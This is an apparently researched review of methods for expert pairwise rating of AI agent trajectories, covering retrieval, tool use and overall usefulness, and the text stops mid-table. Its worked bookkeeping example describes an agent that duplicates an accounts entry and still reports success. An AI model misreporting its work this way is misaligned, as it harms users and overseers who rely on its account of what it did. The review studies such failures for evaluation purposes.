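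Hawking, Thomas and colleagues (2009) noted in *New methods for creating testfiles* that even long lists of results from two very different search engines inside a company may leave out correct answers. They proposed letting employees tag any useful document they found later by browsing or searching again.

Agents are also harder to compare because they write their own queries. When two search engines answer the same query, an assessor can judge both result lists against it. Two agents may send ten different queries between them, and a relevance label made for one query may be wrong for another. Judging each result only against its own query would also reward an agent for writing easy queries.

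For expert raters, I would be the wrong measure to count pages at all, and a list of necessary facts works better.

Counting facts instead of pages changes the result for the tenant. Run A covers both rules, one from the ordinance and one from the tenants' guide, while Run B covers only the state rule, three times. An expert's list may also have gaps, so raters should be able to add a fact that either run finds and then check both runs for it.

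### What search-engine researchers learned from comparisons

Side-by-side judgement of retrieval is older than language-model agents. In *Evaluation by comparing result sets in context* (2006), Thomas and Hawking built a search tool that showed sets of results in adjacent panels and asked the searcher to judge them. People could use it whenever they needed to search, including for searches of private documents. In *Experiences evaluating personal metasearch* (2008), Thomas and Hawking built the panels into a working tool that searched all of a person's usual sources, and gave the tool to volunteers.

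People who use side-by-side panels judge a whole set of results, so they can take gaps and repetition into account. Hawking and colleagues found the method invaluable for comparing two or three systems, but inefficient for comparing many and impractical for tuning one.

Carterette and colleagues tested whether preferences are easier to give than grades. Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages assessed results for 51 queries. They graded pages on a five-point scale in some judgements and chose the better of two pages in others, with no option to call them equal. When one assessor preferred a page, another made the same choice about 76% of the time. Preferences inferred from the grades agreed about 66% of the time, with a simulated coin flip deciding between pages with equal grades. If assessors would agree on more than 80% of those equal-grade pairs, the grades would give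 higher agreement than the direct preferences.

Preferences were also faster to make, taking a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. Part of the saving came from keeping the preferred page on screen for the next comparison, but preferences were still faster when a page appeared for the first time. Assessors were inconsistent in using an option to mark a page as "definitely" better. These judgements were of single pages and took seconds, so they offer only modest support for comparing trajectories that take an hour to read.

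Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues (2009) asked 65 people to choose between two orderings of the same ten search results, and found that presentation significantly affected their choices (*Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results*).

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, used Thomas and Hawking's side-by-side method with 296 crowd workers, who tended to prefer the lists of results that scored better on measures built from relevance judgements. In a pilot, people could not reliably judge results for an ambiguous query, so the team gave each worker a specific information need to imagine. Raters of agents also need to know the user's situation. If they don't know that the tenant faces a large rent increase, they can't tell that the ordinance matters.

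Sanderson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Smith and Kantor in which some people used a search engine that showed only results from rank 300 onwards. These people found relevant items as successfully as people using the normal version, apparently because they issued more queries. An agent may likewise run many searches to compensate for a poor search tool.

### How well do graders agree on relevance?

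Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, gave agents a tool for searching textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records to answer questions about images and video of operations. The agents' queries had no existing relevance labels, so two surgeons graded 50 searches on whether the result matched the topic, met the query's constraints and covered the information requested.

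The two surgeons' ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.460. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the weighted form penalises small disagreements less than large ones. GPT-5, grading with the same instructions, had a weighted kappa of 0.574 with one surgeon and 0.539 with the other.

GPT-5 may have followed the written criteria closely while each surgeon departed from them in a different way, and 50 searches are too few to support strong conclusions about the gap. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 grades better than a surgeon. It does support using a model as an additional grader, and it shows that surgical training doesn't by itself produce a shared standard of relevance.

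The tool returned one item per search, so the team reported precision at 1, with estimates from 57% to 82%. This measures how well the items matched the agents' queries, so an agent that searched for the wrong thing and got it would still score well. The team attributed failures more to the queries than to the search tool.

Krishnan found much weaker agreement between people and a model. The agents worked in a simulated household and had to find records of earlier tasks whose steps they could reuse. For example, a record of washing an apple and putting it in a cabinet should help with washing a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer. Human annotators judged 200 pairs of a new task and a retrieved record, and marked 152 as irrelevant. GPT-5 also rejected 89.5% of those 152, but kappa was only 0.178. These figures imply that GPT-5 accepted only about a quarter of the 48 records that people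 considered relevant.

Krishnan's explanation is that people gave credit for partial matches. If the new task is to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, a record of heating a plate and leaving it on a table still contains useful steps. People accepted records that an agent could adapt, while GPT-5 accepted only closer matches to the whole procedure. Either standard is defensible, but the instructions need to specify one. With a "useful in part" grade, raters would not have to mark such records yes or no.

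### The cost of checking everything

Zhan and colleagues' audit gives an idea of how long a thorough check takes. To test their automatic evaluator, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science and fact-checking experience checked 20 trajectories. Each trajectory had about 155 actions and 286 claims, or about 8,800 items in total. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, and the team did three rounds. The annotators' kappa was 0.83 before they discussed their differences, far above the surgeons' 0.460. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may agree more readily on small factual questions than on degrees of relevance.

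Rating works out at 75 to 150 minutes per trajectory, or two and a half to five hours per pair, so one rater would need 100 to 200 hours for 40 pairs. Zhou and colleagues' experts needed less than 50 hours for the same number of pairs. The 100 to 200 hours exclude the work of splitting the trajectories into separate actions and claims, which language models had already done.

Wang and colleagues reduced the work by having two language models flag possible errors for experts to confirm, correct or add to. Seven experts still spent more than 300 hours each, or at least 45 minutes per trajectory on average. They found process errors in 36.9% of the successful trajectories.

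Most reviewers don't have time to do this for every claim. They can instead identify the claims that would change the answer if they were wrong, and check the evidence for those in both runs. For the tenant, that is mainly the notice period.

### Citations that nobody opens

Raters who are short of time may look only at the list of citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what can go wrong. On the team's public platform, people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better response. The team collected more than 12,000 votes and found that responses with more citations tended to win.

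For about 800 conversations, the team used language models to compare each claim with the page it cited. Responses with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29), but so did responses with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These correlations don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. A response that makes more claims can include more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, and users may have liked it for its detail. "Irrelevant" also includes pages that were close to the subject but didn't establish the claim. Still, if users had been checking sources and marking responses down for bad ones, the two coefficients should have been further apart. To keep citations from swaying the vote, Miroyan and colleagues switched them off in a separate comparison of models with and without search.

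The type of source is also an unreliable guide to retrieval quality. Responses that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with voters, and those that cited social media or community platforms did slightly better. In one example, voters sensibly preferred a response to a sports news question that cited a news outlet over one that cited Wikipedia, because the outlet had more current information. But a general preference for social media over an encyclopedia would mislead raters on many other questions.

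Expert raters may be more careful than the public. Three experts agreed with users' votes 68% of the time on a sample of 100, excluding ties, but this test did not measure whether the experts were less impressed by citations. Without opening the sources, an expert can still judge the aim of the queries, notice an obvious gap and spot a false claim, but can't judge whether the cited page supports an unfamiliar claim. Such a rating partly measures how well sourced the answer looks, so anyone who publishes it should say that the raters did not open the sources.

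Checking is easier with a trajectory than with a finished answer, because the tool results often contain the text the agent read. Organisers should save any pages missing from the record, as Carterette and colleagues did, since a live page can change between the run and the review.

Opening a few citations at random is a weak safeguard. If one citation in ten fails to support its claim, a rater who opens five has only a 41% chance of finding a bad one, and would have to open 22 for a 90% chance. Checking the citations the answer depends on is a better use of time, but it can still miss errors. A rater who opens the statute cited for "30 days" will find that figure there, and will catch the error only if they know to look for the city's ordinance.

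## Judging whether tools were used soundly

A rater who has already judged the evidence in two trajectories doesn't need to judge the quality of the web pages again, and can focus here on how the agent operated its tools. Tool operation matters most when a tool does more than look something up, because an agent can repeat a poor search but may not be able to recall an email or restore a deleted file.

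Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to convert a €2,400 invoice to dollars at the rate for 3 March and enter the amount in the company's accounts. The agent has web search, a calculator, tools for reading and writing the accounts, and a currency tool that accepts a date.

In Run A, the agent calls the currency tool without a date and gets today's rate. It corrects this by calling again for 3 March and gets $1.10 per euro. It works out $2,640 on the calculator and writes that to the accounts. The write request times out, so the agent reads the accounts, finds the entry and stops.

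Run B searches the web and finds the 3 March rate in a news story. It also works out $2,640 on the calculator and writes it to the accounts. Its request times out too, but Run B sends it again without checking the accounts first, so they now show the invoice twice. Both runs end by telling the bookkeeper that the invoice is in the accounts at $2,640.

### Six questions about the calls

| Question | Run A | Run B |
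|---|---|---|
| Did the task need a tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent pick the right one? | Yes | Not for the rate, because the currency tool was better suited |
| Were the inputs correct? | Not at first | Yes |
| Was the order sensible? | Yes | Not at the end, because it should have read the accounts before writing again |
| Did it recover from errors? | Yes, twice | No, its retry created a duplicate |
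| Did it use the results? | Yes | Yes |

Whether a call was needed is the hardest of these to judge, as with the calculator in the filing-fee example, so the instructions have to define when a call counts as needed. Raters should also look for calls the agent should have made but didn't. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accepted a user's claim without calling a tool to verify it.

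The inputs to a tool call can be valid but still poor. *Memory-Conditioned Tool Calling for Camera-First Visual Agents* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives only a photograph and has to decide what to look up. Three raters scored its search terms from 1 to 5, where 1 meant generic or off-target, 3 meant partly on topic but shallow, and 5 meant specific and suited to the person who took the picture. They rated the final response separately. Across 800 images, giving the agent invented notes about the user raised the average score for search terms from 3.74 to 4.21. The raters were company staff and the team did not calculate how well they agreed, so the wording of the scale is probably more useful to other organisers than the averages.

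### One verdict on the pair

The six answers are notes towards a single verdict. For the bookkeeper's task, the question could be "Which run used its tools more soundly, given what the agent knew at each step?", with these anchors:

| Verdict | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better | Run B made a tool error that could have changed the answer or done harm, and Run A avoided or repaired it | B entered the invoice twice, A checked first |
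| B better | The same advantage, in favour of Run B | A kept today's rate, B used the rate for 3 March |
| Tie | The differences could not have changed the answer or done harm | Both entered the invoice once, and A looked up the rate twice |
| Neither sound | Both runs made a serious error and left it unrepaired | Both entered the invoice twice |

Under these anchors Run A wins, because it repaired its missing date and Run B never repaired its duplicate.

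Harmless redundancy leads to a tie. Fan and colleagues label single steps in a similar way, counting a redundant restatement as neutral and repeating a failed action without changing the approach as harmful. Redundancy stops being harmless when each call costs money or keeps the user waiting. Organisers who care about that can set a limit in advance, or ask about efficiency in a separate question so that raters don't confuse it with correctness.

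When a run succeeds by luck, raters should consider what could have gone wrong. If Run A had never corrected its date, but today's rate happened to match the rate for 3 March, the amount would still be right and the bookkeeper would have no complaint, so the vote on usefulness need not be lower. Raters should still count the missing date against the run when they vote on tool use, because the next invoice would probably come out wrong. A rater comparing two runs also shouldn't penalize an agent for bad luck, such as requesting the right page when the server is down. Fan and colleagues label such a step neutral.

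### ToolEval and its successors

Pairwise comparison of tool use goes back to at least 2023, when *ToolLLM* introduced an automatic evaluator called ToolEval. The project gave language models access to more than 16,000 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs use outside services. An agent could solve most tasks in countless ways, so the team could not specify one correct path for each. ToolEval instead gave ChatGPT an instruction and two solution paths and had it choose the better one.

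ToolEval first decided whether each path had passed. A pass beat a fail automatically, so ChatGPT compared only pairs in which both paths had passed or both had failed. It used six criteria:

| Criterion | What made a path better |
|---|---|
| Information richness | A final answer with more of the necessary information |
| Factuality | A more accurate account of what the agent did and what failed |
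| Reasoning | A more detailed reason for failure, if the task remained unsolved |
| Milestones | The number of milestones reached along the way |
| Exploration | More potentially useful APIs tried |
| Cost | Fewer repeated calls, if both paths used the same number of APIs |

ChatGPT judged each pair at least four times, and the majority verdict was final. The win rate was the share of comparisons a system won against a fixed baseline, with each tie counted as half a win.

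Only the last three criteria concern the path. The others concern the final answer, so ToolEval's win rate mixes tool use with usefulness. The exploration criterion is also questionable. Run A would win on it because it used four different tools and Run B used three, but that has little to do with why Run A is better. An agent that tried every plausible API before settling on the first one would also do well.

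The win rate also should be read alongside the pass rate. Claude-2, working step by step without backtracking, passed only 6.8% of tasks on average but won 30.7% of its comparisons outright. A failed path can't beat a passing one, so most of those wins must have come from pairs in which both paths failed.

To check the evaluator, the team had people judge runs on 300 instructions. ChatGPT agreed with them 87.1% of the time on whether a path passed and 80.3% of the time on which of two paths was better. The paths in the second comparison came from two versions of ChatGPT as the agent, one of which could abandon a path and try another. The 80.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with each other, and *ToolLLM* describes that agreement only as relatively low. Some experts preferred a path that reached the answer with a few calls, others one that tried many APIs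 to cross-check the information. Han and colleagues' raters also split evenly when two car-booking runs differed only in their tool calls. Instructions to raters can settle part of this disagreement by stating how much checking the task deserves.

Later work mostly improved the evaluator and the tasks. *AnyTool* (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with people 96.5% of the time on whether AnyTool's solutions resolved the user's request, while GPT-3.5 agreed only 73.9% of the time. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT did the judging. Some tasks were also impossible, or became so when the outside services changed. *StableToolBench* (2024) therefore kept only the 765 of the original 1,100 tasks that language models judged solvable, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator throughout.

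The next version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), shifted the focus from the model's path to its final answer. It added a score for whether the final answer completes the request. The rationale was that users need the answer and care less about how the model reached it. That is reasonable for a question about the weather, but not for the bookkeeper, who gets the same final message from both runs even though one of them leaves a duplicate entry.

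Researchers still report the pairwise measure. In *ToolGate* (2026), language models compare execution plans and results with those of a fixed competing system. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) still counts ties as half-wins, which affects some systems much more than others. In its raw counts for the 765 solvable tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B tied with the baseline 84 times and ToolLLaMA-7B only once, so the rule raises LLaMA's win rate from 29.2% to 34.6% and leaves ToolLLaMA's almost unchanged at about 55%.

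### Scores that people have given

Human ratings of tool use are scarcer, and the studies that collected them used different scales. In the 2024 study *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents*, three volunteers rated 30 cases on a three-point scale. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 for the order of the tool calls ("executability") and 0.71 for whether the results could support an answer ("utility").

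An agent can score higher on executability without scoring higher on utility. On tasks about films, the ToolLLM method scored 2.26 for executability, well above the 1.89 for a simpler step-by-step agent, but its utility score was slightly lower, at 1.87 against 1.93. The utility gap is too small to mean much with 30 cases. Still, better-ordered calls didn't bring more usable results, so rating only the order of calls would have been misleading. The study's automatic path score compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence, so it doesn't measure whether the results are usable either.

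*Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* presents SPORT, a training method that generates several candidates for an agent's next step and has a language model pick the best. To check the training data this produced, 20 AI researchers scored the choice of tool, the inputs passed to it and the accuracy of the code, and the average scores were above 8 out of 10. Another 20 researchers each judged 50 sets of alternative steps, and their preferences matched the model's 82% of the time.

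Many of those choices may have been easy. Across the training data, 81.9% of the rejected steps produced code errors, compared with 18.4% of the chosen ones. If the researchers saw a similar mix, they could often have picked the step that ran without errors. Choosing between two calls that both work is harder, and the 82% agreement rate doesn't measure how well people and the model agree on those choices. The researchers also judged single steps from one agent, whereas an expert review compares whole runs from different systems.

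#### The Tool Dexterity Index

AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose a formula that turns judgements of tool choice into one number. Each occasion on which the agent could use a tool earns +1 for using the best tool correctly, −1 for using a wrong tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, or 0 if the agent needed no tool and used none. The index is the average:

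TDI = (sum of scores) / (number of opportunities to use a tool)

Run B provides an example. It earns +1 for the calculator, +1 for its first entry in the accounts, −0.5 for searching the web when it had a currency tool, and −1 for writing again when it should have read the accounts:

TDI = (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.125

AlShikh and colleagues convert this from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives 0.5625. The run gets this middling score even though it left an error in a company's books. The index subtracts the same amount for a wrong tool that wastes a second as for one that does lasting damage.

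The scoring also lists no score for calling the right tool with a wrong input, such as Run A's first currency lookup, although "misuse" in the short version of the rules might cover it. It gives no credit for rightly not calling a tool, so an agent that makes two perfect calls and rightly makes none on two other occasions averages 0.5 if all four count as opportunities.

The method requires three experts to mark the best sequence of tools for each task and to agree with a kappa of at least 0.75. That may be feasible for insurance claims with a fixed procedure, but ToolLLM's experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. AlShikh and colleagues haven't shown that experts can agree this closely, because their published results come from 3,000 simulated tasks, for which they set each type of agent's typical performance in advance. The index is best treated as a checklist for raters.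 Its entry for ignoring a better tool is worth borrowing, since people reading a trajectory can easily overlook an option the agent never took.

### Labelling every step

Fan and colleagues tested whether experts can judge tool use one step at a time. They collected 1,000 trajectories from five models on 200 tasks, which ranged from research questions to simulated customer service. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps:

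- +1 if the step was correct and advanced the task, including a step that found and fixed an earlier mistake.
- 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as a redundant restatement or a request that failed for outside reasons.
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence or breaking a policy.

An expert was someone who had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and who had passed a test. The two experts gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.767.

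Part of that agreement may come from help the experts received. Pilot studies had shown that people struggled with the more complex tasks, so the annotators could see official solutions and labels from three language models. To measure the influence of the models' labels, the team had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without them. The new labels matched the original ones 84.06% of the time. The models' labels may have influenced the annotators somewhat, but that doesn't seem to account for most of the agreement.

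One labelling rule also affects how to read the figure. After an error, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If steps 4 to 9 depend on step 3, two experts who agree that step 3 was wrong will usually agree about the rest, so those seven labels are closer to one judgement than to seven.

#### Why the labels don't add up to a verdict

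Step labels show a developer where a run went wrong, which a single verdict can't do. But the share of correct steps is a poor way to choose the better run, because it can favor one that stops early. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to stop before it could make more mistakes.

Labels for individual steps also don't always match the final result. In failed runs on BFCL, a benchmark for tool calling, 64.3% of the steps were correct. In successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, 14.0% of the steps were wrong. One bad step can make a run fail, but a run can still succeed after several if the agent corrects them or they don't affect the result. A rater who judges the run as a whole can weigh a duplicate entry in the accounts more heavily than three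 clumsy lookups.

Step labels still carry information that a prediction of success lacks. In another test, models chose one of eight attempts at each research task. Choosing first by predicted success and then by step labels beat choosing by predicted success alone for all five models tested, by roughly 2 to 15 percentage points. An expert review could also use step labels to supplement an overall judgement. The rater would give one verdict on tool use and mark the first step that did lasting damage in each run, which takes far less time than labelling every step. Finding that step is difficult, at least for language models. The best of 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the experts' labels on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of trajectories.

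### What reading can't settle

A tool call can pass all six questions and still make no difference to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes and runs code before answering, but the code only displays the original photograph again, and a model without tools answers correctly on its first attempt.

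To study cases that a careful reader might miss, Guo and colleagues examined two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop images, measure things or do calculations. A language model read each trajectory that contained a tool call and judged whether the tool's output was new, whether it was reliable and whether the agent had used it in its answer. People audited 40% of these judgments. If a trajectory met all three conditions, the tool was counted as having genuinely contributed.

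The team then checked how the same agents had done on the same questions when told not to use tools. Where a tool had seemed to supply something important, DeepEyesV2 had answered 59.7% of the questions correctly without tools, and Thyme 79.4%.

In 9.3% of the runs where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the version with tools was right and the version without them was wrong. The reverse was true in 9.4%. Tool calls therefore fixed about as many answers as they spoiled, which nobody could tell from reading only the successful runs.

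Even whether the agent used a result is less certain than it looks. In another test, Guo and colleagues kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but replaced the results with an empty placeholder before the agent gave its final answer. Depending on the type of task, 83% to 94% of its answers stayed right or stayed wrong. An agent may therefore cite a measurement in its reasoning when it would have given the same answer without it.

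These findings cover two agents on image tasks, and the labels came mainly from a language model. Expert readers might have been stricter about what counts as a contribution. A correct answer given without a tool can be a guess, and checking a guess is often good practice. For example, even if a model can give the right exchange rate for 3 March without a tool, the bookkeeper still wants it to look the rate up.

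Raters can therefore judge whether a call was reasonable at the time, but not whether the agent would have failed without it, so the form should ask only about the first. To find out whether the agent would have failed, organisers have to rerun it with the tool switched off, preferably several times, because a single run may succeed or fail by chance. This works for tools that supply information, such as a search engine or a calculator. It isn't necessary for tools that act on the world, since no agent can enter an invoice in the accounts without access to them.

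## Judging overall usefulness

Experts finish a review by judging which run would better serve the person who set the task. Suppose a museum's events manager asks an agent which of three caterers can feed 80 guests on Friday for under £2,000. In run A, the agent reads all three price lists, adds up the costs correctly and returns a nine-page comparison without choosing a caterer. In run B, it reads only two of the lists, also adds up the costs correctly, and names a caterer who is free on Friday and charges £1,840, with a phone number.

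Run A wins on retrieval, because the third price list could have changed the answer, and the runs tie on tool use. Most events managers would still want Run B, because they could book the caterer straight away.

The overall usefulness rating covers factors that the ratings for retrieval quality and tool use leave out, such as whether the answer settles the question, how long it takes to read and whether it presents uncertainty honestly. It also lets the rater decide how much each fault matters to the user who asked.

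### Why not add up the other two scores?

Organisers could drop the question and calculate usefulness from the two component verdicts. Score each verdict +1 if it favours Run A, −1 if it favours Run B and 0 for a tie, then take a weighted sum:

U = w₁ × (retrieval) + w₂ × (tool use)

In the caterer example, retrieval is +1 and tool use is 0, so Run A wins under any positive weights. In the filing-fee example, Run A found the right fee and Run B used the calculator better, so retrieval is +1 and tool use is −1. Equal weights produce a tie, and Run B wins if tool use has more weight, even though the total it calculated is wrong. Adding a third score for clarity would help in the caterer example but worsen the filing-fee result, because Run B had the neater layout.

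A sum has the advantage that anyone can see and change the weights. With a free verdict, one rater may care most about speed and another about sources, and readers can't tell this from the votes alone.

A summed score counts only the faults listed on the rating form. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with LLM judges in *Insights Generator*. Their system reads a large set of trajectories from one agent and writes a report for developers on what goes wrong. They also tested a version without the tool that extracts information from each trajectory. This version's report scored higher than the full system's on the average of three criteria (explaining the mechanism, being specific and being actionable), at 1.68 against 1.50 out of 3 from one judge and 1.76 against 1.49 from the other. But 18.2% of its findings cited trajectories that didn't exist, which none of the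 three criteria penalised.

When the same judges compared whole reports in pairs, both ranked the full system above the weakened one. A coding agent then used the reports to repair the original agent. After repairs based on the full system's reports, the original agent solved at best 34 of 144 tasks. After repairs based on the weakened system's reports, it solved 19, fewer than the 31 or so it solved without any repair. These results illustrate the judges' ranking but don't prove it, because the scores of 34 and 19 each come from a single trial, while the 31 is an average over five, and the judges scored different reports from the ones the coding agent used.

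A free verdict with a short written reason seems better than a computed sum. Organisers can still compute the sum afterwards and read the reasons for the pairs where it differs from the verdict. They should also publish the exact question they ask raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites two reviews in which only 35% and 16% of papers published the questions raters were asked.

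### How WebGPT asked the question

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early and detailed example of judging overall usefulness. It trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions using quotations from the pages it found. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors, who usually had at least an undergraduate degree, compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They saw each answer and its references but not the searches behind it, so they rated outputs, not trajectories.

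The full procedure took about ten minutes per pair. A contractor rated how trustworthy the references were and marked each claim for support and relevance. After doing this for both answers, the contractor compared them on several points, including unsupported information and coherence. The last step was to weigh everything up and compare the answers on overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions told contractors to use their judgement but to give rough priority to these considerations, in this order:

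1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information.
2. Whether it answers the core question.
3. Whether it adds other helpful information.
4. Whether it is coherent and cites its sources correctly.
5. How much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up the list in extreme cases.

A ranked list like this guides raters without setting any weights. The order reflects the project's need for answers that people could check. The events manager might well swap the first two items.

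The contractors also did no research of their own. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The tenant's wrong answer of 30 days would count as supported under this rule, so experts need instructions that let them use their own knowledge.

Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdicts to train their model, and merged "much better" with "better". They tried training it to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. This result doesn't show whether those ratings help diagnose an agent's faults.

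For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, the team hired new contractors, removed the citations and used much shorter instructions. The usefulness question became "all things considered, which answer would be more helpful" to the person who asked. These contractors preferred the best model's answers 69% of the time. Contractors with the long instructions preferred the same model's answers 56% of the time, but they were comparing them with answers from people using the same browser, so the gap between 69% and 56% doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

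Nakano and colleagues trust the comparison with the long instructions more, partly because short instructions leave people's criteria unclear. The short question is still a good one for experts who have already judged retrieval and tool use, because they need a checklist less. The short form's way of rating single answers is also worth copying. If only one answer appeared, contractors rated it alone, and "very bad" meant worse than having no answer at all. The filing-fee answer of $210 belongs in that category.

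### The halo effect

When a rater answers three questions about the same pair, one strong impression may decide all three answers. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike in 1920. A rater who admires Run B's clear recommendation may also think well of its searches, and one who notices an agent's arithmetic mistake may trust its sources less. The review would then report a single impression as three separate results.

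Agreement between the three verdicts doesn't prove a halo effect, because a good agent may deserve to win all three. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Trained human markers' scores for different traits of the same essay had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. Good writers tend to do well on every trait, so the audit used a statistical model to remove the effect of ability. The remaining correlation was close to zero for the markers of one set of essays and 0.26 for the markers of another. But when the audit included LLM judges in the model alongside the same human markers, the human figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The estimated size of a halo effect therefore depends a great deal on how researchers calculate it.

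An experiment can show more clearly than a correlation whether better prose raises a run's retrieval ratings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test in which a model rates one quality of something, with or without a flattering or unflattering description of an unrelated quality. Organisers could run a similar test on people by showing two groups of raters the same pair of trajectories, but with Run B's final answer rewritten for one group in better prose with the same facts. If that group gives Run B more votes on retrieval, the prose is responsible, because the searches are identical.

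#### Which question should come first?

Nakano and colleagues ask for the component ratings before the overall verdict. This order keeps the verdict from influencing those ratings, because raters have not yet chosen a winner. However, a rater who has just marked four unsupported claims may think about little else when judging usefulness.

Asking about usefulness first gives a judgement closer to an ordinary reader's reaction, but raters who have already chosen one run may then be reluctant to fault its searches. Adding a second usefulness vote at the end doesn't remove this problem, because the first vote can still influence the component ratings. If half the raters judge usefulness before the components and half judge it after, organisers can at least check whether the order made a large difference.

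Using separate raters is a stronger remedy. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, collecting judgements in separate tasks makes ratings on different criteria less correlated but costs more. In an agent review, one group could read the task and the two answers and vote on usefulness, while another group reads the searches and tool calls without the final answers.

The second group could not then tell whether the answer made proper use of what the agent had found. The first would miss any damage not mentioned in the answer, such as an invoice that the agent entered twice before telling the bookkeeper that all was well. Usefulness raters therefore need to see the outcome, in this case the state of the accounts, as well as the answer. For a small review with few experts, it is probably good enough to ask the component questions first and use separate usefulness raters for a sample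 of the pairs.

### What people prefer when they vote

Some studies ask only for an overall preference. In *MATRIX*, Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to use tools on tasks that involve images and files. In a blind test, people compared its outputs with those of the untuned agent on 20 tasks from GTA, a benchmark of everyday requests. They preferred the tuned agent 66% of the time and the untuned one 21%, with 13% ties.

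Ashraf and colleagues don't report the number of participants. There must have been more than one, because 66% of 20 tasks is 13.2, which isn't a whole number, but readers can't calculate a proper margin of error without the number of votes. The result also covers only 20 tasks. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that people found the tuned agent's outputs more accurate, helpful and relevant, although participants only said which output they preferred. Accuracy is a plausible reason for that preference, because the tuned agent scores higher for correct answers on the full benchmark, at 65% against 42%.

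Sun and colleagues collected far more votes on their DSArena platform, along with the voters' reasons. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes comparing how agents built on 12 language models analyzed the users' own data. For each comparison, the user chose one model and the platform chose the other. Both agents used the same software and tools, and the platform randomly assigned their sides and hid the models' names until the user voted.

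Users gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes and could tick more than one reason per vote. They chose "More complete" for 60.9% of these votes, "More accurate" for 48.5%, "Better charts" for 31.8%, "Better report" for 23.8%, "Better code" for 18.2% and "Faster" for 11.1%.

Claude Opus 5 came first overall, winning 324 of its 366 comparisons. It also led among votes where raters gave completeness or charts as their reason, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes where they gave accuracy. A developer who looked only at the overall ranking might choose the wrong model for work in which accuracy matters most.

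#### Features of the winning analyses

People can't always say what swayed them, so Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis and compared them with the votes. They used a regression that controlled for the strength of the two models, first with one feature at a time and then with all nine together. They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.68 means that when an analysis's lead on that feature grows by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rise by a factor of 1.68. If the two analyses were otherwise evenly matched, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 63%.

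| Feature | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with all nine features | 95% interval with all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.36 to 2.14 |
| Longer running time | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.29 to 1.99 |
| More tables | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| More files | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| More tool calls | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.74 to 1.55 |
| More words | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |

Experts tend to rate agents that make more tool calls as more useful, but this association nearly disappears once the regression accounts for the other features. Agents that make more calls also tend to run longer and produce more figures and tables. The interval around the adjusted estimate is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction.

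The figures and tables may not have won votes by themselves. A thorough analysis usually needs more of them, and the regression can't measure whether the statistics are right. Running time is also hard to interpret because it probably reflects extra work that users could see in the result. They had already waited by the time they voted. When users stopped an unfinished run after its rival had finished, 80.6% of the stops came within ten minutes. An expert who reads two finished runs has not waited for either one, so the instructions should state how soon the user needs an answer.

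### Where users and LLM judges disagree

Sun and colleagues then asked three language models to judge 500 of the pairs under the same blind format. All three agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time, but the rankings of the 12 agents that came out of their votes matched the users' ranking less closely:

| LLM judge | Agreement with users' votes | Rank correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
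| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
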